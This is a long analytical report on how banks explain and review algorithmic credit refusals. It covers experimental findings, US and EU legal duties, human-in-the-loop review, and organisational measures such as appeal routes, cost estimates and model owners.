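*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a study for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), tested something closer to understanding. The researchers asked 8,860 British adults to imagine being five different credit applicants and to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision on each, and paid them for correct answers. The algorithm had approved one applicant and refused four, three of them wrongly.

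One wrong refusal used a debt-collection record that contradicted the applicant's profile. Another used only the applicant's debt-collection accounts and did not take into account an income of £180,000. In the third, the algorithm left out relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

The simplest explanation listed all the data available to the algorithm, the source of that data, and the average for past applicants. The fullest explanation covered only the factors the algorithm had used, but added how important each factor was, whether it helped or hurt the applicant, and the exact rule behind the decision.

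| Share of participants who | Simplest explanation | Fullest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the correct refusal | 94% | 93% |
| Challenged the refusal based on a false record | 92% | 93% |
| Challenged the refusal based on one factor | 77% | 59% |
| Challenged the refusal that ignored relevant facts | 51% | 31% |
| Identified the most important factor | 67% | 85% |
| Considered the information sufficient | 62% | 78% |
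| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | 76% |

The fullest explanation helped more people identify which factor mattered most and made them feel more capable of challenging a mistake, but it also made them worse at noticing bad logic. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see a rule may check whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether the rule makes sense. In support of this, adding the rule to an otherwise identical explanation cut the share who challenged the one-factor refusal from 71% to 59%.

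The people given the simplest explanation accepted the correct refusal as often as anyone else, so they weren't just suspicious of every refusal. But the experiment had only one case of each kind, and a refusal counted as wrong if it conflicted with the researchers' prediction of missed payments. Participants could check the false record themselves, but recognising the other two errors required a judgement about credit risk that many people would find difficult.

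This result is awkward for loan officers who want to explain refusals well. A customer who hears the exact rule may understand why the system refused the loan but be less inclined to object if the rule is bad. The experiment had no human messenger, so an officer might make customers even less inclined to object by defending the rule, or more inclined by pointing out what it leaves out.

### Talking to someone who cannot change the answer

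Customers may want to deal with a person for reasons that have little to do with information. In Yonder/FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, an April 2026 survey of 5,026 British bank customers, 59% were highly concerned that more AI in financial services would leave them unable to discuss their needs with a real person. But 31% of those who used AI saw a benefit in not having to discuss financial difficulties with another person. Some customers may therefore find it more embarrassing than comforting to hear a refusal from an officer.

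Offering customers a human contact can change what they do. Business Report's *How providing a human touch online can pay dividends* describes an experiment in which approved loan applicants were far more likely to take the loan if the lender's messages offered a human contact. Knowing that somebody was available seemed to help even people who never got in touch. But these applicants had already been approved and might never need the contact. A refused applicant is more likely to call, and will then find out whether that person can do anything about the refusal.

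*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* cites research in which people were more likely to pursue legal action if they felt that a company using automated decisions had treated them poorly. A courteous officer could therefore reduce a bank's legal costs even if the refusal is wrong and the customer never learns the reason for it.

### Real customers and real refusals

Research on this subject has plenty of participants but very few people whom a bank had actually refused:

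| Study | Participants | Decision | Real refusal by a lender? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, branch experiment | 130 bank customers | Investment advice | No |
| Experiment described by Business Report | Real loan applicants | Approved loans | No |
| Yalcin and colleagues | Participants in ten studies | Approvals and refusals, including loans | No |
| *Artificial intelligence (AI) in FinTech decisions* | 503 customers of financial technology firms | Credit decisions in experiments | No |
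| Bortne | People imagining an application | Mortgage replies | No |
| Schoeffer and colleagues | 397 online participants | Other people's refused loans | No |
| Belton and colleagues | 8,860 British adults | Imagined credit decisions | No |
| Mayer and colleagues | 15 customers of a German bank | Meetings with loan officers | Yes, in some cases |

In the table, only the puzzled customers at the German bank heard a real refusal from a loan officer, and that study had no comparison group. People who need the money might examine a refusal more carefully than someone earning a small bonus in an online experiment. They might also be too upset or embarrassed to take in the explanation, and an officer could help by going through it slowly or calling back the next day.

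## What the law requires lenders to explain and review

In the United States, a lender must give refused applicants its actual main reasons. A false explanation does not meet this requirement, even if it satisfies the customer. In the European Union, customers can also ask for a person to review the decision. Neither system gives the customer a right to the loan.

### Specific reasons in American law

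The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law against discrimination in lending, entitles refused applicants to a statement of the specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, normally gives the lender 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant, and requires it to name the principal reasons. A lender cannot just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant's score was too low. An officer who tells a customer only that the system refused the loan would not satisfy the regulation, even though the statement is true.

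Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The commentary does not set a number of reasons but advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help, which is probably why printed lists often stop at four.

However, the lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that it was too short. Similarly, a lender could probably give "length of credit history" as a reason to the simulated customer whose 24-year record had counted against them. The lender also doesn't have to provide the customer's figure, a figure for comparison or a counterfactual explanation. Most of what the American bankers wanted to tell their customers goes beyond the legal minimum.

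When a lender relies on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and tell the customer about the right to get a free copy and dispute mistakes. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the main factors behind it. A customer whose report lists the same debt twice may find the report more useful than the list of reasons.

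### Whether the guidance on complex models still stands

A lender that uses a complicated model may not know why the model refused someone. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, concluded in a circular that such lenders must still give specific reasons, and that failing to understand their own technology is no defence (CFPB, 2022).

The following year, the bureau addressed its sample refusal forms, which contain a checklist of common reasons. It concluded that lenders may not tick the closest reason if it isn't the real one (CFPB, 2023). If a model marked an applicant down because of their profession, for example, ticking "insufficient projected income" would probably break the rule.

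Neither circular is still in effect. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its official list, *Withdrawn Guidance*. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Rescinds Dozens of Regulatory Guidance Documents in Major Regulatory Shift* (2025) reports that the bureau told people not to rely on the documents or enforce them while it reviewed them further.

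This had a limited effect, because the circulars only interpreted ECOA and Regulation B, which still apply. FinRegLab (2026), a research organisation, likewise says that lenders using machine learning must explain the principal reasons specifically and accurately. The point about the checklist is also in the regulation's own appendix, under which a lender does not comply "by simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed". Customers' lawyers have lost an official statement that an opaque model is no excuse, but they can still point out that the law contains no exception for one.

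### The OCC's framework and its critics

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework in November 2026 for examiners reviewing how banks use AI. OCC (2026) calls AI "Super Intelligence", the term in a recent presidential order, and lists credit decisions among its uses. It suggests more direct human oversight where a failure would have worse consequences. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the framework sets no enforceable standards and does not change banks' legal obligations.

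Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, thinks the OCC's AI guidance leaves borrowers unprotected. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group objects that the guidance does not address the risk that a model will reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, and that it lets banks decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending. The group also complains that the guidance omits the basic supervisory principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks.

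The complaint about unexplained refusals is partly aimed at the wrong document. In a footnote, the OCC says its November framework is mainly for generative AI and agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Ordinary credit models come under the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which three banking agencies issued together in April. ECOA applies to all of these systems. The complaint will matter more if banks let language models write the reasons for refusals or let agents decide on loans, since the November framework would then apply directly.

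Better Markets has a stronger case on responsibility. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the board and senior management "may" set limits on AI risk and name accountable executives. That gives examiners something to ask about, but it is much weaker than requiring the board to answer for the model. Better Markets also calls the framework inconsistent on whether AI is a separate category of risk. The OCC tells examiners not to treat it as one and does not require a separate limit for AI risk, yet the framework suggests that boards may set such a limit. These statements are compatible because the limit is optional, but they give a bank little idea of what the OCC wants it to do.

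American examiners also check for less than they used to. OCC (2025) announced that the agency would no longer examine banks for *disparate impact*, where a seemingly neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group. It still examines them for *disparate treatment*, where a lender treats people differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Tolomia (2026) reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise AI, including its use in lending, in every routine examination, though mainly to gather facts. If examiners are not checking for a harmful factor, the reasons lenders give customers become a more important way to notice it.

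### European limits on automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect people. Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Under Article 22, a lender may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the customer explicitly consents. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

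In December 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. This rejected an argument once open to lenders and credit agencies, that Article 22 did not cover credit scores because the agency only calculated a number and somebody else decided. In the case, a lender had refused a woman a loan, and she asked the credit bureau SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave only a general account, citing trade secrecy. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

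The Court was concerned that if only the bank counted as making a decision, the customer could demand an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how the agency had calculated the score. Many loan officers similarly do not know how their own bank's system works. The ruling also makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off every score, but it does not settle how much independent thought the employee must give for Article 22 not to apply.

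A February 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria addressed what the explanation must contain. Bauer and colleagues describe how an Austrian consumer was refused a mobile phone contract because of a negative score, but later received a score indicating very good credit standing. The company cited trade secrecy to resist explaining the difference. The Court held that people have a right to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles applied to their data. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

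A mathematical formula alone is not an adequate explanation under this ruling, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. Bauer and colleagues read this as support for counterfactual explanations of individual cases. They also think the right could in principle extend to a model's learned parameters if these helped the person understand or contest the result.

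A bank like Main Finance, whose supplier did not disclose its decision rules, still owes its customers an explanation, so it needs a contract that entitles it to the information needed to give one. A phrase such as "unstable financial situation" would be hard to defend as an account of the procedure.

### The new rules on consumer credit

The Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) goes further than the GDPR. Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026, so courts have had almost no time to interpret it. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages. As with any directive, customers rely mainly on the national law that implements it.

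Article 18 applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data. Under the GDPR, by contrast, lenders can dispute whether a decision was *solely* automated. The customer can request human intervention from the lender, which has three parts:

- a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision
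- the chance to express a point of view
- a review of both the assessment and the decision on the loan

After a refusal, the lender must also tell the customer that it used automated processing and how to contest the result. A customer who thinks the officer made the decision would have no reason to ask for a human review. An officer who hides the system's role could keep the customer from using the right to one, unless the bank discloses that role in its letter.

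### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. A developer must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. They should be able to interpret its output, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse it where necessary. The lender must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority.

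Article 86 gives customers a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Bauer and colleagues point out that this is the only rule in the Act focused on consumers, and interpret it as a safeguard for cases that other laws miss. The Consumer Credit Directive will probably be more useful to most refused borrowers, because it lets them request a review.

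The Act originally scheduled these duties for 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The version of the Act published in 2024 may therefore give the wrong date, so lenders need to check the amended version. The Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it may not apply to many of the German systems in HIIG's interviews, which used fixed if-then rules. The GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive have no such exception.

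### When an officer invents a reason

An American officer might make up a new income threshold, as one officer at the German bank did, while the bank sends the customer a letter with the correct reasons.

Whether an officer's invented reason puts the bank in breach of ECOA depends on how the bank has chosen to provide its reasons. It can include them in every refusal letter, or the letter can invite the customer to request them within 60 days. The bank may answer such a request orally if it also offers to confirm the answer in writing. If the officer's words are the bank's answer, an invented reason clearly breaches the duty. Regulation B excuses some inadvertent errors, such as clerical mistakes, but not a made-up income threshold, which is deliberate.

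A bank that has already sent the correct reasons has a good argument that it complied with ECOA. But federal law also prohibits lenders from deceiving consumers. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a customer acting reasonably and concerns something that matters to the customer's choices. A false reason from an officer can easily meet this test, because it can lead the customer to work on the wrong problem. An accurate letter does not automatically correct the deception, especially if the customer trusts the officer more.

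An invented reason can also damage the bank's defence in a discrimination case. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), an employment case, the US Supreme Court confirmed that a jury may infer discrimination partly from the fact that an employer's explanation was false. Many courts use a similar approach in lending cases. If the letter cites the customer's debts but the officer blamed their income, the bank will have to explain the discrepancy, even if the model's decision was lawful.

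European law is probably stricter. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits false statements likely to change a consumer's decision about a transaction. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a cable company had misinformed a single subscriber about the period covered by a bill. The Court of Justice held that one false statement to one customer was enough to breach the directive, even though the company had made an honest mistake and the customer could have found the correct information himself.

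By that reasoning, a correct letter would not protect a bank if its officer gives the customer an invented reason that is likely to affect what the customer does next. If the false reason discourages the customer from applying again for a smaller loan, the bank would seem to have only a weak argument that a refused customer has no transaction left to decide about. An invented answer also fails to meet the requirements of the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive if the customer has formally asked for an explanation under either law.

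Officers can still use their own words. Replacing "delinquency" with "a missed payment" is helpful and lawful. Officers can also add general advice, as long as they do not present it as the reason for the refusal. If an officer does not know what "unstable financial situation" means, admitting this is much safer for the bank than making up a threshold. The bank still has a duty to explain, so someone else must then do it.

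### Whether the officer counts as human intervention

An officer who cannot change the result does not provide the human intervention that Article 22 of the GDPR requires. Guidelines that the European data protection authorities finalized in 2018 call for a reviewer who has "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision" and who thoroughly assesses all the relevant data, including anything the customer adds. The guidelines are not binding, but an intervention that could never alter anything would make the right to contest a decision pointless.

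For the same reason, the original decision is still solely automated even when an officer is present. The guidelines require human involvement to be more than a token gesture, and an officer who learns of the refusal when it appears on the screen was not involved in deciding it. This is true even if the officer can correct the customer's data, because the officer still cannot weigh a severance payment or a medical bankruptcy that the model leaves out.

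The Consumer Credit Directive counts explanation as part of human intervention. An officer with enough information can explain the assessment and listen to the customer, but the lender must find someone else to review the decision.

| Rule | Applies since | What it requires | Can an officer without power to change the result do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | Long established | Giving the actual principal reasons | Yes, if the bank provides them |
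| GDPR, Article 22 | May 2018 | Human intervention in a solely automated decision | No |
| Consumer Credit Directive, explanation | 20 November 2026 | Explaining the assessment and hearing the customer | Yes, with enough information |
| Consumer Credit Directive, review | 20 November 2026 | Reviewing the assessment and the decision | No |
| AI Act, human oversight | Originally due 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay | Overseeing the system with the necessary authority | No |

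Under the AI Act, a bank could give the power to override its model to a central team and not to loan officers in its branches. The law therefore does not guarantee loan officers any authority of their own, even where it guarantees the customer a review.

American federal law gives refused borrowers no general right to have a person reconsider a lender's decision. Bauer and colleagues report that California privacy regulations approved in September 2025 will require businesses, from 2027, to offer an opt-out from automated decisions and a way to appeal them. Under the regulations, human involvement requires someone who can interpret the output, considers other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. But California's privacy law exempts data covered by the federal financial privacy act, so these rights will probably do little for most bank customers.

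### Who is liable

The lender is liable in nearly all these cases. Under ECOA, a customer can sue a creditor for any actual loss and for punitive damages of up to $10,000. Regulation B defines a creditor as someone who regularly participates in credit decisions, including setting the terms. An officer who only passes on the result hardly fits this definition, so losing the power to decide should make the officer harder to sue under ECOA.

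In Europe, the GDPR requires the organisation that controls the data to pay compensation for damage caused by a breach of the regulation, and authorities can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In a 2024 case, the German company juris argued that an employee had ignored its instructions. The Court of Justice held that an organisation does not escape liability just by showing that someone acting under its authority caused the damage, so a bank cannot simply blame its staff. After the SCHUFA ruling, a credit agency may also have to answer for its score.

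None of these laws makes a branch manager automatically liable for a reason an officer made up. American bank regulators can take action against individual managers and employees who break the law, but that is separate from the customer's claim against the bank. A manager who told staff to make up reasons would face much more legal risk than one who didn't know they were doing it.

Britain assigns more responsibility to individuals. When a bank breaks the rules, regulators can act against the senior manager in charge of that part of the business who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The Financial Conduct Authority's conduct rules also require most bank staff to act with integrity, and its guidance gives misleading a customer as an example of a breach. A British loan officer who knowingly invents a reason for a decision could therefore face personal consequences, but these rules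 give no ground for punishing an officer just because the model was wrong.

An employer can still discipline an officer for a wrong refusal even if no law holds the officer responsible. The contract and employment law determine whether that is allowed, and the statutes on credit and data protection offer the officer little help.

### Whether a human in the loop is a good safeguard

Laws that require a person with authority assume that this person will catch mistakes. In 2026, some supervisors openly questioned relying on this assumption. They included executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board who, Alexander reported in May, put a firm's overall accountability first. Their doubts are reasonable because the human in the loop may only explain decisions, as the ECB found at some banks.

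The OCC's framework retains human oversight and distinguishes two forms of it. As Morrison Foerster summarise them, a human *in* the loop reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it, while a human *on* the loop monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. A loan officer who receives a finished refusal fills neither role. The framework lets banks choose the level of human involvement according to a decision's consequences, how easily they can reverse it and how many decisions the system makes. A bank could reasonably use this to justify monitoring small loans as a group instead of approving each one.

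A bank needs both accountability at the top and review of individual cases because they solve different problems. A board that takes full responsibility for its model has good reason to test it and fix widespread errors, but it will not notice that the system has misread one customer's payslip. A reviewer can correct that error but cannot tell from one file whether the model treats thousands of customers badly.

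The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises the city's banks, has raised similar questions in a discussion paper on AI agents in banking. According to Contestability's *Making agentic banking decisions contestable*, a response that graduate student Kerry Thornhill submitted in November 2026, the paper sets out preliminary views and creates no new obligations. The discussion paper proposes telling customers about the use of AI, offering them human help and review, keeping human oversight meaningful, and making decisions traceable.

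Thornhill argues that supervisors should also distinguish the power to explain a decision from the power to change it. Thornhill's example is an invented customer, Mei Lau, who earns HKD 24,000 a month in salary and HKD 6,000 from a contract for services. The loan requires an income of HKD 30,000. In one version, the bank's agent mistakes the contract payments for transfers between her own accounts. A human reviewer reads the statements and the contract, corrects the mistake and withdraws that reason for refusing the loan.

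In the other version, the agent makes no mistake. The bank's rule excludes income from any contract that the client can end with less than 90 days' notice, and Mei's contract allows 30. She accepts that the calculation is correct but asks why such income should count as zero. The reviewer does not know, so they ask the department responsible for the policy and do not present a possible reason as the bank's. Mei's application remains refused in the meantime, and the reviewer tells her that her objection is still open.

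Thornhill has not tested this approach with customers or at a bank. But the second version shows a limit of human review that the European rules leave largely unresolved. A reviewer may have full power to correct a customer's file but none over the rule that caused the refusal. The law clearly entitles Mei to an explanation of how the bank applied its rule, but it is much less clear that anyone has to justify the rule to her.

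## Organisational designs that support explanation and correction

In the imaginary case of Mei Lau, the reviewer could correct her file because the bank had given the reviewer that job. In the real workplaces that Lee and colleagues studied, however, employers often brought in AI systems for productivity or coordination, and what workers would have to do became clear only afterwards. Lee and colleagues recommend deciding, before a system goes live, where it sits in the chain of decisions, who will answer for its output, and what those people will need.

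When a bank forbids overrides and leaves explanations to its loan officers, the harder question is what those officers need. They may need clearer reasons, more skill, feedback on their own mistakes, someone to refer doubtful cases to, or permission to admit that they don't understand a refusal. The bank may also find that someone else should give the explanations.

### Reasons written for the customer conversation

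When officers mask a refusal, it is often because they cannot use the reason for it. Lee and colleagues propose "relay-capable" explanations, which a worker can pass on to the person affected and which include alternatives and counterfactuals.

For the freelance translator, "unstable financial situation" might become: "Your balance typically moves by €4,000 in a month, compared with €1,500 for customers we approved. We would have approved this loan if yours had moved by €2,500 and everything else had been the same. We did not consider why your balance moves." The translator could then check the figure, mention the large invoices or ask clients to pay monthly.

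The last sentence of that explanation is there because people in the credit experiment by Belton and colleagues more often missed facts the algorithm had ignored when they saw only the factors it had used. Two of the explanation versions limited to those factors did slightly improve people's ability to catch a false record. A good explanation probably needs to show both which facts counted and which important ones did not, and none of the four versions did that.

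Mayer and colleagues advise staff to use terms their clients already know and to ask clients which explanations they find useful. They also warn against treating the software's explanation as finished, so the officer should start from the written reason and adapt it to the client's questions.

A customer who learns that their card debt was too high can game the counterfactual by borrowing from a relative to clear the card, then reapplying the following week while owing as much as before. The bank can reduce this by suggesting changes that have to last several months. Officers can also misuse counterfactuals, as they could misuse test functions. The bank should also state how long it will stand by a suggested change, in case it retrains the model.

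Before using new explanations, a bank could plant errors in some sample refusals and test whether customers notice them. British conduct rules already require firms to test their communications with customers where appropriate. Asking people how confident they feel is a poor substitute, because confidence and accuracy changed in opposite directions in Belton and colleagues' experiment.

### Training on real cases

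Even when the reasons for a decision are clear, an officer may be unable to tell an odd refusal from a sound one. HIIG recommends regular training for front-desk staff and risk analysts in how the system works and what its limits are. Staff without this knowledge may accept everything the system produces, or doubt too much of it.

A little training could lead staff to trust the system too much. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) describes a study of clinical decision-support software in which people with moderate knowledge of AI over-relied on the software more than novices or experts did. Loan officers, unlike clinicians, cannot reject the system's decision, but after a half-day course they might defend bad refusals with more technical language and more conviction.

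A better session would use the bank's own refusals. Officers read an application, write down what they expect the system to decide and why, and then see the decision and the recorded reasons. One of the model's developers explains the surprising cases. Some files contain a planted error and others come from completed reviews, so officers also learn whether the refusal was right, much as the seed sorters learned how their seed had performed. The studies that Berger and colleagues re-analysed suggest that explanations alone are not enough.

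Main Finance could not run such a session without a new agreement, because its supplier did not share the decision rules. Some useful training is much easier to arrange. Russel Griggs, who independently reviewed how banks handled appeals against refused business loans, gives an example in the British Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2014). At one bank, the staff who made large loans happened to share a room with those who made small ones. They walked about and talked to each other, which Griggs called good training.

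Experienced and new staff probably need different explanations. One radiologist in Lee and colleagues' study designed one version of an explanation for experts and another for trainees. Experts generally wanted brief signals they could check against their own judgement, while trainees needed the reasoning spelled out.

A bank can easily report that every officer has completed a course, but the course can easily become a lesson in defending the model. Training can also help a dishonest officer if it reveals which details nobody verifies. Developers can explain how the model treats debt or irregular income without disclosing this.

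### Hearing from refused customers

Masking lasted at the German bank partly because officers rarely learned that customers had noticed it. Mayer and colleagues recommend that managers organise sessions where staff and clients discuss problems with the explanations, or set aside time for feedback during meetings. This suits a seed company, where the same managers come back every week. But a refused borrower has little reason to attend a session at the bank, and is likely to give a polite answer if the officer asks whether everything was clear.

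A bank could call a random sample of customers a month after refusing them loans and pay them for ten minutes of their time. It would ask what reason the officer gave, what the customer did next and whether another lender approved a similar loan. Someone outside the branch would compare the reason the customer reports with the recorded reasons and tell the officer the result. If many customers refused under the same reason code get loans elsewhere, the code is worth investigating, although those approvals don't prove the refusals wrong, because other lenders may charge more or accept more risk.

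Officers who choose which customers to call will choose the friendly ones, so the selection has to be random. Satisfaction scores are also risky because they may reward the officers who mask most fluently. Customers forget or misreport details, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of a problem, but ten from one branch probably indicate one.

Mayer and colleagues suggest that other audiences, such as senior managers and technical staff, could also lead experts to rethink their explanations. A developer who sat in on a few refusals, with the customers' permission, would soon learn how people interpret the phrase "unstable financial situation".

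### A review route to someone with authority

Even when a wrong refusal is well explained, somebody has to be able to change it. Lee and colleagues recommend designing this *case repair* into the system so that workers don't have to rely on informal workarounds. In a bank, that could mean a field for the missing fact, a named person who must read it and a deadline for the answer.

British business lending provides a long-running example. From April 2011, firms with a turnover of up to £25 million could appeal against a refusal by a participating bank for any reason, including that it seemed unfair. Another lender at the same bank, usually a more senior one, then reviewed the case. In the first year there were 2,177 appeals, and the banks overturned 39.5% of the decisions. *Leave to appeal* (Griggs, 2013) counts a decision as overturned if bank and customer reach any lending agreement that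 satisfies both, so the figure includes some firms that got less than they had asked for. According to the trade publication MPA, there had been almost 19,500 appeals by March 2017, and banks had overturned 31.4% of the decisions.

Griggs told the Treasury Committee that nine times out of ten the second lender asked for more information. Griggs (2016), in *SME remedies*, adds that banks often reversed their refusals of small firms because the firms had not supplied the correct information at first. Owners were unsure what counted as revenue, or mixed personal and business costs. Much of the benefit therefore came from a second chance to get the facts right, which an officer with no power to override could help with.

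In one case, a bank refused to lend to a woman with a good business because her credit score had fallen. She had dropped off the electoral register after moving in with her boyfriend. Her bank manager took a while to find this out. Once the woman knew, she registered again and got the money.

Several banks tracked the loans they had made after appeals. Griggs told the committee that in most cases these loans defaulted at the same rate as the banks' other loans, but he gave no figures and acknowledged that some banks would disagree. The loans went to the minority of refused firms that a second lender had picked out, usually with better information, so their default rate doesn't justify the conclusion of one MP, Jesse Norman, that the banks were adding no value by choosing between borrowers.

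Customers can use an appeals process only if they know about it. The Law Society of Scotland's *Loosening the purse strings* reports that after nearly three years, both Griggs and the government thought too few businesses knew about theirs. Letting loan officers flag doubtful refusals partly solves this problem.

A bank reviewing its own decisions may also be reluctant to admit mistakes. Bank of Ireland assigns two independent reviewers to each business appeal and aims to answer within 15 working days. A business that is still dissatisfied may be able to go to an outside service, described in gov.ie's *Credit Review*, that handles refusals of credit between €1,000 and €3 million. The Irish government says on gov.ie that this service led to €82.8 million of lending that banks would not otherwise have offered.

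### What a review route costs

These schemes serve businesses. Consumer loans are usually smaller, so the cost of reviewing each one matters more.

Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 consumer loans a month and 200 of those refusals (2%) are wrong, meaning that the bank's own policy would have approved the loan if the facts had been correct and complete. This count excludes customers who would have repaid despite a high estimated risk, because nobody can identify them.

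Officers flag 400 refusals, and a quarter of the flagged refusals are wrong. If the reviewers recognise every error and spend 45 minutes on each case, then

errors found = 400 × 25% = 100, half of the total

time spent = 400 × 0.75 = 300 hours

time per correction = 300 / 100 = 3 hours.

That is work for about two full-time reviewers. If the officers flag no better than chance, only 2% of their flags are right. The reviewers still spend 300 hours but find only eight errors, which is 37.5 hours per error. In general, the review time per correction is the review time per case divided by the share of flags that are right.

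| Refusals the bank reviews | Cases | Errors found | Hours | Hours per correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled flags | 400 | 100 | 300 | 3 |
| Flags no better than chance | 400 | 8 | 300 | 37.5 |
| Skilled flags plus 1,600 random ones | 2,000 | About 117 | 1,500 | About 13 |
| Every refusal | 10,000 | 200 | 7,500 | 37.5 |

The third row shows what happens if officers also send cases for review to end difficult meetings with unhappy customers. The extra 1,600 cases contain only about 17 more errors, and each takes 72 hours to find.

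The bank profits if a correction earns more than it costs. The earlier car loan earns €800 if the customer repays and loses €6,000 otherwise. If 4% of the corrected customers default, the bank earns an average of €528 on each. At €50 an hour, a correction costs €150 with skilled flags and €1,875 with random ones. The bank breaks even when about 7% of flags are right, so officers' flags need to be right only about three and a half times as often as random ones.

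Reviewers will also make mistakes. If they wrongly approve 15 of the 300 sound refusals and a fifth of those borrowers default, the bank loses €8,400. It is still €29,400 better off after paying the reviewers. That figure excludes the officers' time and the benefit to 100 customers who get a loan they should have had.

The bank will know about only the 100 errors it found. The other 100 are among the 9,600 refusals that nobody flagged, about 1% of which are wrong. Griggs told the committee that among refused businesses that had not appealed, the share that could have appealed was "well below 5%". Such a low share is not necessarily reassuring, since the 1% here accounts for half of all the errors.

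To estimate how many errors it misses, the bank has to review a random sample of unflagged refusals. A sample of 500 takes 375 hours to review and contains about five errors on average. By chance it could easily contain three or eight, which would put the estimate at 58 or 154 missed errors. The bank would do better to review a few dozen refusals a month and combine the results over a couple of years.

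The share of decisions that reviewers overturn is an ambiguous measure. In Britain, the share for refused bank loans fell from 39.5% in the first year to 28.7% in the year to March 2017. According to MPA, Griggs largely credited a new step in which banks looked again at a proposal before refusing it, but stricter reviewers or weaker appeals would also have lowered the share. The fall wasn't steady, since City A.M.'s *Banks treat small firms better as fewer loan rejections overturned* gives a rate of 20.8% for part of an earlier year. A bank can also lower the figure deliberately by upholding more refusals.

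### Pay, and permission to say "I don't know"

The German officers feared they would lose respect or even their jobs if they admitted confusion. Their managers could have changed this with a simple rule. An officer who did not understand the reason for a decision could say so to the customer, provided they logged the question and called back with an answer within three working days. The rule would make it misconduct to invent a reason, but not to ask about one.

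Officers could say "I don't know" just to avoid effort if there were no log. The log lets a manager see how many questions an officer asks and how many customers get a reply. If an officer asks about the same code every week, either the officer isn't learning or nobody has given a proper answer.

Pay matters too, because bonuses for lending volume gave officers at another European bank a reason to keep editing applications. In the clinical study that RAND describes, people relied less blindly on the software when researchers held them accountable for the accuracy of their decisions or for their overall performance. Officers who cannot override the system do not make the decision, so the nearest equivalents they could be held accountable for are accurate data, truthful explanations and good flags.

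It is hard to reward officers for good flags. If the bank pays for the share of flags that are right, officers will flag only blatant typing errors. They might flag 40 cases and be right about 36, or 90%, but find only 18% of the month's 200 errors. If the bank pays for each error found, they will flag every case. A bank should track both the share of flags that are right and the share of errors found, but it would be safer not to attach much money to either. A supervisor who regularly asks officers how they checked an application may do more good.

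### A named owner for the model

A reviewer corrects one file at a time. Suppose that officers find 100 of the 200 wrong refusals made in a month, and that 40 of those 100 come from a data supplier that lists some debts twice. If the missed errors follow the same pattern, fixing the data would prevent 80 wrong refusals, including 40 that no officer had noticed. The organisation therefore needs someone who can see patterns across files and has the power to act on them.

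*Explaining decisions made with AI* (Leslie and Briggs, 2021), a workbook from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, recommends assigning ultimate responsibility for making a system's decisions explainable and giving people a capable human contact for questions and challenges. An organisation should also be able to tell them who is accountable at each stage, including any outside supplier. This is good-practice advice, not a trial result, but it addresses the problem of the customer who tries four departments and finds nobody responsible.

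The owner would also receive questions about the rules themselves, such as why Mei Lau's contract income counts as zero. The owner could justify the rule, change it or admit that nobody remembers the reason for it.

A bank can defeat the purpose of naming a model owner by giving the title to a junior analyst, who then takes the blame for a model they cannot change. A good test is whether the owner can suspend the model without first asking the supplier. At Main Finance, where the supplier's board approved at least one new lending criterion, giving an owner that power would have required a different contract.

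Officers could also use the owner as an excuse. Mayer and colleagues cite the Dutch tax scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, as a warning about staff who hide behind a tool. An officer who sends every awkward question to the owner is hiding too, although the customer at least reaches someone who can act.

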